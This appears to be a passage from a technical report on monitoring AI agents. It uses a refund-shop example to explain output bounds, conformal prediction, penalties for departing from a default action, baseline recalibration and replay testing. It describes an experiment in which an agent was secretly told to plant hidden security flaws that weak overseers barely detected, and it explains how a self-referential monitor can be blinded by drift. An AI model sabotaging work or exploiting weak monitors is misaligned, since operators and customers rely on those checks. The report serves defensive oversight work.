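| Rejected alternatives | Not named | Not named | Poorly from the agent's own report; better by repeating the decision, at greater cost |

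The joint guidance therefore asks for more than Article 12 does, and some of what it adds is the hardest to verify. It describes agents' decision-making as opaque and warns that long reasoning chains produce large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract useful information from. It recommends interpretability tools to make the reasoning behind decisions observable, but does not explain how an operator should check whether the recorded reasoning is faithful. An operator can save the reasoning as advised and still give it less weight than the tool calls. In the refund shop, a missing stock check could justify an immediate alert, because an independent log would confirm that the check never ran. A sudden fall in the number of rejected replacements would be a reason to repeat some stored requests before raising an alert.

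## How expected bounds on outputs are set and checked

Software can check an output without access to the agent's reasoning. For example, it can compare a refund with the shop's records before the shop pays it. Choosing what to compare an output with is harder.

### Four kinds of bound

| Kind of bound | Example in the refund shop | Who sets it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | No refund above $500 | The manager who answers for losses | One figure suits every case |
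| Logical condition | No refund larger than the price paid | Staff who know the policy | The records it compares are correct |
| Learned range | A refund within $12 of the predicted amount | An analyst chooses the error measure and coverage rate, and past cases supply the figure | New cases resemble old ones |
| Limit on a total | No more than $35,000 in refunds a day | The finance team | Normal volume is predictable, and the count includes every payment |

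A fixed limit of $500 would stop a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle but allow a $400 one. A logical condition, such as requiring that a refund not exceed the purchase price, would stop both. Neither check would detect a $20 refund to a customer who was owed $40, although a range learned from past refunds might.

If the shop's 600 daily refunds average $50, the average daily total is $30,000. If requests are independent and refund amounts have a standard deviation of $40, the daily total has a standard deviation of about $1,250, so the $35,000 limit is four standard deviations above the average. An agent that overpaid every customer by 10% would raise the average total by only $3,000, to $33,000, which is still below the limit.

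The kinds of bound also differ in what software should do when an output falls outside the bound. A refund above the price paid is almost always an error, so the payment system can block it. A learned range excludes some correct refunds by design, so refunds outside it are better sent for review.

### Knight Capital and the need to check totals

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its automated router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this router failed on 1 August 2012.

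Knight had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting that Knight had reused for the new software switched the old code on. The old code used to count completed trades and stop when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

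Knight checked that each order's price was within 9.5% of the best price on offer, but a repeated order at an ordinary price would pass this check. The price check also did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions built up, but had not connected that limit to any software that could stop trading. The monitoring screen on which senior staff saw the positions grow did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when volume was high.

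The SEC found that Knight had violated a rule on market access. The rule requires a broker's controls to stop apparent duplicate orders and orders that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period. The controls must also stop orders that would breach capital thresholds for a customer or the whole firm. The broker sets these limits and thresholds, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

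A refund agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the payment tool is slow to confirm, and the agent retries until it has sent the same $40 refund 50 times. No single payment exceeds the price of the kettle, and the extra $1,960 leaves the daily total within its limit. A limit on the total refunded for each order would stop the second payment. That total has to include payments awaiting confirmation, or the check would miss the retries, much as Knight's position limits for some trading groups did not count outstanding orders.

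### Conformal prediction

The $12 in the table could be somebody's guess. Conformal prediction instead derives it from past errors and attaches a coverage rate, the share of cases in which the range should contain the right answer. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe a common version, which the shop could apply as follows:

1. Build a formula that predicts the right refund from the order price and the complaint.
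2. Take 999 other past refunds for which staff have established the right amount.
3. For each one, calculate the absolute difference between the formula's prediction and the right amount. This is its score.
4. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the threshold.
5. For a new request, allow any amount within that threshold of the prediction.

If the 950th smallest score is $12 and the formula predicts $40 for a new request, the range runs from $28 to $52. A refund of $60 would fall outside it.

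The coverage rate follows from ranking the new request's score with the 999 old scores, from smallest to largest. If the new request resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The score is no larger than the threshold if it takes one of the first 950, so the range has a 950/1,000, or 95%, chance of containing the right amount. This holds however poor the formula is, although a poor formula produces a wide range.

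Stated precisely, the assumption is that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable, which is called exchangeability. It fails if the shop raises its prices, starts selling refrigerators or changes its policy on partial refunds. A $12 margin is generous for a kettle but tight for a $900 refrigerator, so the shop might score each case by dividing its error by the predicted amount, as Gibbs and Candès do when predicting the volatility of share prices.

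Even under exchangeability, 95% coverage is an average over all requests. Suppose 90% of refunds are for household goods, with coverage of 99%, and 10% are for electronics, with coverage of 59%. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, but the range misses the right amount for 41% of electronics refunds. Calculating a separate threshold for electronics would fix this if the shop has enough checked cases. A 95% threshold requires at least 19 checked electronics refunds, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest error among them, so one unusual case can set it.

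The coverage rate is also a poor measure of how well the range detects mistakes. If the agent paid the right amount every time, the range would still flag about 5% of its refunds, or 30 a day. If it paid $30 to a customer who was owed $40, the range of $28 to $52 would not flag the error. To learn how many wrong refunds the range detects, the shop needs to test it on known wrong refunds.

### Adjusting the range after each outcome

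When cases change, a threshold from old data may miss far more than 5% of right amounts. Gibbs and Candès correct for this with adaptive conformal inference, which widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. Write *α* for the target miss rate, here 0.05, and *αₜ* for the rate used to set the range at step *t*. Let *errₜ* be 1 if the right amount falls outside the range and 0 if it falls inside. The update is:

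*αₜ₊₁* = *αₜ* + *γ*(*α* − *errₜ*)

The step size *γ* controls how fast the range adjusts. With *γ* = 0.005, the value in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers *αₜ* by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025. One miss therefore cancels 19 successes, the ratio implied by a 5% miss rate. Starting from 0.05, a single miss moves the threshold from the 950th to the 954th smallest score.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After *n* refunds with *m* misses:

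*αₙ₊₁* = *α₁* + *γ*(*nα* − *m*)

Rearranging gives the gap between the actual and the target miss rate:

*m*/*n* − *α* = (*α₁* − *αₙ₊₁*) / (*γn*)

This gap shrinks as *n* grows, provided that *αₙ₊₁* cannot run off to extreme values. It cannot, because the method makes the range unlimited whenever *αₜ* falls below 0. An unlimited range never misses, so the next update pushes *αₜ* back up. Above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so *αₜ* comes back down. Each step is smaller than *γ*, which keeps *αₜ* between −*γ* and 1 + *γ*. The result is:

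|*m*/*n* − *α*| ≤ (max{*α₁*, 1 − *α₁*} + *γ*) / (*γn*)

For the refund shop, with *α₁* = 0.05, the right-hand side is 191/*n*. After 1,000 refunds, the miss rate could in theory be as high as 24%. The bound falls to one percentage point after 19,100 refunds, or about 32 days. A larger *γ* tightens this bound but makes the range swing between too wide and too narrow.

Unusually, the proof makes no assumption about the data, so the guarantee still holds when customers, prices and agents all change, but it is weaker as a result. An operator could reach a 5% miss rate by allowing every amount for 19 requests and none for the twentieth, and this would satisfy the formula as well as a sensible range would.

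Gibbs and Candès ran a more practical test on daily share-price volatility, with a target of 90% coverage. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four for which a version with a constant *αₜ* clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the failure came during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version performed well on all 12 stocks, and on the four displayed, its coverage over two-year periods stayed within the variation expected by chance. Their theory for shorter periods assumed a known rate of change, a particular statistical model of the data and a prediction formula that is never refitted. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes all three assumptions as unrealistic and gives a result without them.

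*CAS* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to an agent that searches for information, because the agent's own behaviour keeps changing. An operator who uses this method for monitoring has to choose carefully which outcome updates the range. If staff supply the right amounts, the range follows changes in what customers are owed, but if the shop counts a miss whenever the agent's own payment falls outside the range, the range follows the agent. Suppose the agent begins to overpay by $15. Many payments fall outside the range at first, and each one widens it. The alert rate would return to about 5% however badly the agent behaved, so the shop could no longer detect the change from that rate. It could still notice the problem by tracking the width of the range in dollars.

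### Penalising departures from a default action

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use similar feedback to decide which action an agent may take. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, requires a default action that the operator considers safe. In the refund shop, this could be escalation to a member of staff. Several overseers, which may be smaller language models, score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty for an action *a* is the sum, over all the overseers, of the difference between its score and the score of the default *a₀*:

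Δ(*a*) = Σ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a₀*)|

The system then selects the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where *U* is the agent's own rating and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the agent rates a full refund at 0.9 and escalation at 0.3, and the overseers' scores differ by 0.8 in total. With *λ* = 0.70, the refund scores 0.9 − 0.56 = 0.34, so the system chooses it. If *λ* is above 0.75, the system escalates instead. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalises an action that every overseer considers better than the default.

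After each action, the system observes a loss *ℓₜ* between 0 and 1 and changes the weight:

*λₜ₊₁* = *λₜ* + *η*(*ℓₜ* − *α*)

With a target loss rate *α* of 0.05 and a step size *η* of 0.1, one wrongful refund raises *λ* from 0.70 to 0.795, which is enough for the system to escalate the next similar request. Each action without a loss lowers *λ* by 0.005.

The guarantee has the same structure as the one for adaptive conformal inference. Let *L* be the weight at which the system always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss, so *λ* stops rising soon after it passes *L*. Adding up the updates over *n* decisions gives:

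average loss ≤ *α* + [(*L* − *λ₀*)/*η* + 1] / *n*

If *L* is 2 and *λ* starts at 0, the last term is 21/*n*, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 decisions.

#### Tests on programming tasks and text games

The main experiment used 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with limits of 4, 8 and 12 turns. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The shortest attempt, which was always honest, was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project. Selecting a patch with the hidden flaw counted as a loss for the system.

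For comparison, the last column of the table shows the calculated share of issues that a system would be expected to solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the thorough patch and the default. The proportions of the two are set to give the same share of flawed patches.

| Selection rule | Flawed patches selected | Issues solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
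| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but the feedback rule would push it towards those targets even with poor overseers. The overseers' contribution is the difference between the last two columns, one or two issues out of 300. In this experiment, they were barely better than chance at telling flawed patches from equally thorough sound ones.

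The feedback rule was more impressive when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the probability of a hidden flaw from 20% to 80% for the middle 100 issues and then lowered it again. With a 5% target, the system selected flawed patches in 6.7% of cases in the first period, 6.1% in the second and 3.8% in the third. Under a majority vote by the overseers, with a threshold refitted to the accumulated results, the rate rose to 18.2% in the middle period.

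The overseers seem to have helped more in the second experiment, on text games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can gain points by acting unethically. In one game, a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5 points, compared with 54.0 without oversight. A random mix with the same violation rate would have earned about 46 points. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and labelled the violations, and those labels determined the default action. A refund agent would usually have a less well-informed default.

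Keeping the loss rate low can also require the system to choose the default often. In an earlier version of the programming test, with simpler settings, the system chose the default in 66.5% of cases when the target loss rate was 5%, and in 21.1% when it was 20%. At 66.5%, the refund shop's staff would receive about 665 requests a day instead of 100.

### When losses arrive late or never

Both feedback rules depend on knowing whether an output was right. The refund shop may learn this weeks later, when a warehouse worker opens a returned parcel or a customer disputes the payment. Overman and Bayati show that if every loss arrives within *D* decisions, the bound on the average loss after *n* decisions grows by *D*/*n*. They describe this increase as temporary because it shrinks as *n* grows, but it can last a long time. With 1,000 decisions a day and a delay of up to 30 days, *D* is 30,000.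 The increase is 100 percentage points after 30 days, which makes the bound useless, and still 8.2 points after a year. Actual losses may be much lower than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

Other methods for handling delay have similar drawbacks. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) splits the decisions among separate copies of the method, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before it handles another. With a delay of 30,000 decisions, the shop would need 30,000 copies, and each would handle about 12 decisions a year. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates the range whenever an outcome arrives and discards outcomes that arrive after the maximum delay. Its error terms grow in proportion to that maximum.

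*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) distinguishes delayed feedback from missing feedback, where the outcome never arrives. Some outcomes go missing because nobody can follow every open case, so *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes the choice of which cases to track, and for how long, in its method.

The reason for a delay or gap matters more than its length. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on systems that retrieve documents, proves that late labels do not break its guarantee if the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Refunds probably violate this condition, because a customer who receives too little may complain the same day, while one who receives too much has no reason to write.

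The agent's choice can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. If it grants a refund for an undamaged kettle, someone may notice the mistake when the kettle is returned, but if it wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may shop elsewhere without anyone learning of the error. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related situation, in which the software learns the right answer only if that answer falls within the range it chose.

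Counting a decision as correct because nobody complained would make the controls too loose. In the gift-card example, 30 customers are wrongly refused each day, which is a loss rate of 3%. If only one in ten of them complains, the recorded rate is 0.3%. That is below the 1% target, so the penalty weight falls when it should rise. Overman and Bayati's analysis of noisy feedback covers errors that average out to zero, but missed complaints always make the recorded loss too low.

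The shop could instead update the weight only after the random staff reviews, which can also reveal the agent's habitual mistakes. Missing complaints would then no longer matter, and the results could arrive within a day or two. But with 20 reviews a day, *n* would grow by only 20 a day, so the 21/*n* term in the earlier example would take 105 days to fall to one percentage point.

Very rare, serious losses require another approach. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to catastrophes. One mistaken $1 million refund would hardly affect a yearly average over 365,000 decisions. The fixed $500 limit would stop it without needing feedback.

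### Bounds on free text

The refund agent also writes to customers, and its messages have no natural scale like dollars. Some of their contents can still have exact bounds. Software can check that the amount in the message equals the amount paid, that the order number is correct, and that a refusal explains how to appeal. An expected range for tone or meaning is much harder to define.

One option is to create a scale by having a second language model rate how unsuitable each message is. The shop could rate 999 approved messages this way and use the 950th smallest rating as its threshold. Conformal prediction would then ensure that about 95% of future acceptable messages pass, if they resemble the old ones. This would be true even if the second model gave ratings at random, but then about 95% of bad messages would pass as well.

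Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, replace the numerical range with a set of texts. They study an agent that configures a mobile-phone network from an operator's written request and then reports the results. The operator may later ask what the report would have said if the request had been different. The paper's method, conformal counterfactual generation, estimates the network conditions during the original run, then replays the agent with the new request and the same random choices. Repeating this with several estimates of the conditions produces several possible reports.

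The method keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it differs enough from those already in the set. It stops once the set contains a report that scores above a further threshold. To choose these thresholds, the researchers used 150 pairs of original and altered requests for which they knew the true alternative report. A set failed if a judge, also a language model, found no report in it that matched the true one closely enough. The researchers accepted thresholds only if they produced so few failures that the result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above the target. For a target of 10% and a test at the 5% level, a single choice of thresholds could have at most 8 failures in 150.

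Averaged over 50 random divisions of the data, the failure rate on 150 further pairs closely followed the target. In a separate test of single reports, GPT-4 judged the method's version closest to the truth in 92 of 100 cases. A fresh run of the full system with the new request was judged closest in the other 8. It probably did worse because it did not reproduce the original conditions.

These results show that a coverage guarantee can apply to free text, but the guarantee depends on the judge. If the judge accepts a report with a wrong figure, that report counts as a success. The researchers could also obtain the true alternative reports by rerunning a network emulator under identical conditions, whereas a shop handling refunds cannot send the same customer two different messages and compare the reactions. The shop could instead ask staff to write acceptable replies to a few hundred old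 complaints and test whether the agent's reply to each complaint matches at least one of the staff replies.

### A wrong refusal that breaks no bound

Suppose one of the wrongful gift-card refusals concerns a broken $40 kettle. The payment is $0, which is below the fixed limit and no larger than the price. The daily total goes down. The message is polite, states the correct order number and explains how to appeal. The output passes every check so far as normal.

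A learned range can exclude a wrongful refusal, where the customer gets $0 instead of $40, only if the formula predicts legitimate refusals well enough. Suppose staff have checked 999 requests about $40 kettles, and the right outcome was a full refund in 849 of them and a refusal in 150. If the formula predicts $40 every time, it has 849 errors of $0 and 150 errors of $40. The 950th smallest error is $40, so the range extends $40 either side of the prediction, from $0 to $80, and includes every refusal. To exclude a wrongful refusal, the formula would have to account for why staff refused those 150 requests.

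The shop could write a lower bound as a logical condition, such as "if the product arrived broken and the customer reported it within 30 days, the refund or replacement must be worth the full price". This would detect the gift-card error, as long as the shop records the damage and the date separately from the agent's account. Somebody would also have to think of the condition. Upper limits are easier to think of because the shop loses money when the agent pays too much, while the customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal.

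Calibrated Collective Oversight can make this imbalance worse if the operator chooses the wrong default. A shop that regards refusal as the cautious option would record no loss when the agent refuses, and each wrongful payment would push the agent towards more refusals. Overman and Bayati tried four ways of choosing the default in their programming test and got flawed-patch rates of 9.8% to 11.1% against a 10% target. That test counted only hidden flaws as losses, so an honest patch that failed to fix the problem did not count as one. In the refund shop, failing to help the customer is a loss. Escalation is therefore a better default than refusal, although it also causes harm if customers wait weeks for an answer.

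## How a baseline is recalibrated

Adaptive conformal inference can recalibrate a range by formula because each verified outcome shows whether the range contained the right answer. A baseline of decisions usually lacks this feedback, so its operator has to choose which runs to include, how quickly older runs lose weight, what triggers an update, who approves it and how to store earlier versions.

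### Which runs to include

A baseline built from all recent runs may include the faults it should help detect. If the payment tool failed for two days last week and the refund agent escalated half its requests, keeping those days in the data would make heavy escalation look normal. CloudWatch, a monitoring service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lets operators exclude periods such as deployments from the training data, as AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* explains.

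Faults that nobody has noticed yet are harder to exclude. *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (Tokars, Burkom and colleagues, 2009) describes a partial solution from disease surveillance, where software looks for unusual numbers of patients. A common method, C2, compares today's count with the mean and standard deviation of seven recent days. It skips the two days just before today so that the start of an outbreak does not raise the baseline. The refund shop could leave a similar gap, but two days would be too short for errors that are discovered only when a customer returns a parcel weeks later.

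Excluding too many runs can also make the range too narrow. Suppose refund amounts for one type of product follow a bell curve, and the shop's range covers the middle 95%. If the shop drops the 5% outside the range and recalculates the standard deviation from the rest, the new range is 13% narrower. The shop would then flag about 9% of refunds even though the agent has not changed, and each further recalculation would narrow the range again. The shop can avoid this by returning flagged runs to the data once a reviewer has cleared them.

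Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose stricter entry conditions for agents at financial institutions. Their baseline is an average of the agent's chains of thought, after software converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The sample must cover the agent's documented tasks, including unusual cases and hostile inputs, and its runs must not differ too much from one another. It needs at least 500 runs for the highest-risk agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. People must also mark at least 10% of the runs as acceptable reasoning. For comparison, a 10% escalation share has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points when the shop estimates it from 500 decisions, and 4.2 points from 50.

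### How quickly old data lose weight

A rolling window gives equal weight to each of the latest *N* days and none to older ones. An exponentially weighted average never drops a day completely but reduces its weight as it ages. If *x*(*t*) is today's value and *b*(*t* − 1) is yesterday's baseline, today's baseline is:

*b*(*t*) = (1 − *α*)*b*(*t* − 1) + *αx*(*t*)

Here *α* sets how quickly older data loses weight in the baseline, not a target miss rate as in the formulas for output bounds. With *α* = 0.25, today's data makes up 25% of the baseline, yesterday's about 19% and that from the same day last week about 3%.

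Suppose the refund agent has been escalating 10% of its 1,000 daily requests, and a new policy reduces that share to 6%. The table compares two short memories with two long ones. The random error is the baseline's standard error while the true share stays at 10%.

| Baseline | Random error | Baseline 7 days after the change | Baseline 28 days after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day window | 0.36 points | 6.0% | 6.0% |
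| Weighted average, *α* = 0.25 | 0.36 points | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| 28-day window | 0.18 points | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Weighted average, *α* = 0.069 | 0.18 points | 8.4% | 6.5% |

Baselines with a short memory adapt within about a week, but their random error is twice that of baselines with a long memory. Both errors are small at 1,000 requests a day. At 50 requests a day, the error would be 1.6 points with a 7-day window and 0.8 points with a 28-day window.

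A short window also makes the estimate of normal variation unstable. A standard deviation calculated from seven daily counts is typically off by about 29%, compared with 14% for 28 counts. The true standard deviation of the refund agent's daily escalations is about 9.5, so with a 7-day window, an alarm set at three standard deviations might go off at a change of 20 requests in one week and 37 in another.

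#### Amazon's guidance and the evidence on window length

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on measures such as tool choice and escalation rate to establish a baseline. It then recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable ones. AWS gives no tests or calculations to support these periods, so they are best read as one company's practice. Two weeks of data include every weekday twice, but may miss the end of the month and will usually miss Christmas. AWS has described CloudWatch's own model as training on up to two weeks of data, so an operator who wanted a monthly window would have to calculate it separately.

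Disease surveillance offers some evidence on window length. Tokars and colleagues added artificial patients to real daily counts from 308 US military facilities and 340 hospital emergency departments, and set every method to raise an alert on 1% of days. With other settings equal, lengthening the window from 7 to 14 and then 28 days raised the share of added cases detected from 70.8% to 76.8% and then 79.4% in the military data. In the emergency departments, the share rose from 53.6% to 60.9% and then 64.8%. The longer windows helped because they gave a steadier standard deviation, although they did not predict the daily count any better.

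That may explain why *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* found little reason to lengthen the window in a test on New York City data. The test measured prediction error, and Tokars and colleagues had also found that longer windows did not reduce it. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks*, a study of Ross River virus in Western Australia, found that longer windows generally improved detection. At about one false alarm in 200 days, one method detected 60% of outbreaks within a week using a 28-day window, 33% using 14 days and 40% using 7.

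These results favour a four-week window over a one-week window for an agent that stays the same. They are weak evidence about an agent whose developers change it every week, because a 28-day window would then average data from four different versions.

Tokars and colleagues also found that adjusting for the total number of visits usually improved detection, and the refund shop needs the same adjustment. If it receives 1,500 requests on a day after Christmas, 150 escalations are normal, but a baseline of raw counts would place them more than five standard deviations above the usual 100. Separate baselines for weekdays and weekends improved detection in the military data, where few patients came at weekends. They slightly reduced it in the emergency departments, which were equally busy all week, because each baseline had to include older data to cover enough days.

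#### Matching the threshold to the sample sizes

The alarm threshold depends on how many runs the monitor averages on each side of the comparison. Narayanan and Nagaraj compare an average of 500 approved runs with an average of the latest 100. A simpler method, which estimates normal variation by comparing two halves of the 500, sets the threshold too low because an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250. In their simulation, this threshold flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

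The corrected method draws random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs 1,000 times and sets the threshold from the differences between the paired samples. The simulation used 17 imaginary agents and artificial vectors instead of real reasoning, so its perfect separation of changed from unchanged agents is weak evidence. The effect of sample size does not depend on the simulation. The variance of a comparison between samples of 500 and 100 is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, while splitting 500 runs in half gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008.

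### What triggers an update

Recalibrating on a fixed schedule is simplest, but it may leave an obsolete baseline in place for weeks after a sudden change. It is better to recalibrate after a recorded change to the agent. *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) recommends comparing every shift in behaviour with the deployment log and checking that the kind of change explains the kind of shift. Hirschberg is chief technology officer of ARMO, a security vendor that sells such monitoring. In his example, a data-analysis agent starts using a new access role two hours after its prompt is revised. The timing fits, but a prompt revision does not normally require new access rights, so somebody should investigate before updating the baseline.

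Some changes leave no entry in the operator's log. For example, providers update models under unchanged names, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, the system regularly queries the provider for the current model version and compares a fingerprint of the agent's instructions with the approved one at every run. Neither check would reveal an unannounced update to the model, but running a small set of stored requests every day might.

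| Event | What it can make obsolete | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Baselines of decisions, reasoning and alternatives | Written rules and limits on amounts |
| New instructions | Decisions that the instructions cover, and the wording of messages | Decisions on unrelated requests, if a test confirms it |
| New tool | Expected sequences of calls and the shares of existing options | Limits on amounts |
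| New mix of cases | Daily totals | Decision shares within each type of request |

When the mix of cases changes, recalibrating the baseline may not need new data about the agent. In the earlier example, the agent escalates 2% of easy requests and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of all requests are hard. If hard requests rise to two fifths after Christmas, the expected number of escalations per 1,000 requests is 600 × 0.02 + 400 × 0.42 = 180. The shop can use this figure the same day, as long as the agent still escalates each type at the same rate.

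### Approval and earlier versions

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes an approval process for new model versions. The operator first writes down which failures would be unacceptable, then groups test requests by risk and runs each one several times. If any group crosses its threshold, people review the update before adopting it. Grouping matters because a serious failure in one group may barely change the overall average. Suppose the refund shop's 500 test requests include 20 about recalled products. If a new model gets 10 of these right instead of 19, overall accuracy falls by only 1.8 points.

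Narayanan and Nagaraj go further by voiding the baseline whenever the model version changes. The agent then stops work until it has passed a full set of tests and has a new baseline. A change of instructions also suspends the agent pending review. For the refund shop, a suspension would send all 1,000 daily requests to staff who normally handle 100.

Whichever process the shop follows, it should store each baseline with the model version, instructions, tools, dates of the data, thresholds and approver's name. If a new model performs badly and the shop returns to the old one, it can then restore the old baseline immediately. Vispute and Kadam include the agent, model and prompt versions in every run's record, which would let the shop select only the current agent's runs. The shop should also fix the version of any software that converts text into numbers, because an update changes every comparison.

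### Replaying recorded cases

After a model change, the refund shop can make its first comparison without waiting two weeks. Vispute and Kadam describe a "mock" replay, in which the new model handles a recorded case and receives the tool results stored from the original run. A report then compares the two models' observations and inferences at each step, and their final verdicts. The shop could replay 500 old requests this way to see which ones the old model refused and the new model would refund, without issuing any actual refunds.

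Replay is safe only if it intercepts every tool call. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports a test that replayed ten recorded workloads. None called a live model, but only two ran to completion. The software had substituted the stored model responses but not the tool responses. In a follow-up check, the replayed process tried to open a real network connection. With the same gap, a replay in the refund shop could send a customer a second payment.

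#### When the new model makes an unrecorded call

Suppose the old model read the order and granted a refund, while the new one first asks for the customer's refund history. The old model never requested that history, so the record doesn't contain it. Whatever the replay software returns instead, the rest of the replay may not show what the new model would have done in practice.

Such departures will be common, because even an unchanged model often takes a different path when it repeats a task. In Yagubyan's repeated runs, 60% of first differences appeared within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared ten runs of each of 100 tasks. Pairs of runs by a Llama model agreed 38% of the time at the first step and 13% at the third. Pairs by a Claude model still agreed 74% of the time at the second step.

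*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) stores the result of each model call, tool call and routing decision. During replay, it returns these results in their recorded order to calls with the same name. If the number of calls differs from the record, it raises an error and the replay can stop. It does not detect when calls change order but their counts stay the same, so it could miss a payment that now happens before the order check.

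Chawla and Koul designed the software mainly to test repairs to the code around an agent. In one of their six recorded incidents, an agent issued a refund based on the order number. When they replayed the first model response but ran the payment tool live, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the repaired one. The other five incidents gave the same result. When they also replayed the tool's old result, the test failed in both cases because the repaired code never ran. The part that has changed must therefore run live. The experiment used simulated models, so it does not show how many replays would still work after a switch to a real new model.

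Other systems try to supply missing results. *Firefly* (2026), which generates training data for agents, returns a stored result only if the call is identical to a stored one. If the call differs slightly, such as by requesting another file format, a language model writes a response based on similar stored results. Other calls receive an error. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) also simulates missing results, but keeps them out of the main store so that the store contains only real data.

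An approximate match can mislead the model. *CacheRL* (2026) describes models that called the right tool with reasonable arguments but received wrong data, because the stored result belonged to different arguments. The refund agent might ask about red kettles and receive the stock figure for blue ones. The correct result may also depend on earlier calls. For example, a stock check should return zero after the agent has reserved the last kettle. *TVCACHE* (2026) therefore looks up the whole sequence of calls and, if it finds no stored result, runs the call in an isolated copy of the environment. This is the most realistic option, but the shop would have to maintain a test copy of its order, stock and payment systems.

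If replays stop at unrecorded calls, the completed ones overstate how often the new model matches the old outcomes. Suppose 350 of the shop's 500 replays finish and 343 of those have the same outcome as before, which is 98% agreement. The other 150 stopped because the new model acted differently. If half of them would have ended in a different outcome, agreement across all 500 is only about 84%. The shop should report the number of unfinished replays alongside the agreement rate.

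The shop can restart a decision from its saved state, as in resampling, but with the new model. It can always compare the next action the new model proposes with the old model's, because a proposal needs no stored result. This tests the new model only in situations that the old one created. A model that would have skipped looking up the order record could still pass, because the replay has already supplied the record.

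### Starting without a history

A newly installed agent has no past runs, so its first baseline has to come from written expectations or from similar agents. Some expectations are rules that apply from the first request, such as reading the order before paying, while others are estimates that data should gradually replace. Suppose the shop expects 10% of requests to need escalation and gives this estimate the weight of 500 decisions. If the agent escalates 60 of its first 1,000 requests, the baseline becomes (50 + 60)/(500 + 1,000), or 7.3%. After 10,000 requests at the same rate, the baseline is 6.2% and the original estimate has little effect on it.

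Short-lived instances don't each need a new baseline if they share one for their role. Hirschberg describes how ARMO's product does this in Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes. The product attaches the baseline to the deployment, the shared definition from which all the copies start, so each new copy inherits the baseline's history. Hirschberg's article gives no detection rates.

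Pooling works only for agents that do similar work. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed detections, because a coding agent and an agent that answers questions from documents have very different normal patterns. Even two refund agents may differ, so if the shop adds a refund agent for electronics, it could use the household-goods data as a starting estimate with a small weight, which the new agent's own decisions would soon outweigh.

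The number of runs and the length of the period both matter. The refund agent makes 500 decisions in half a day, but data from half a day cannot show how weekends differ from weekdays. An agent that handles five requests a day would need 100 days to reach the same number, and its model might well change before then.

### Automatic or reviewed updating

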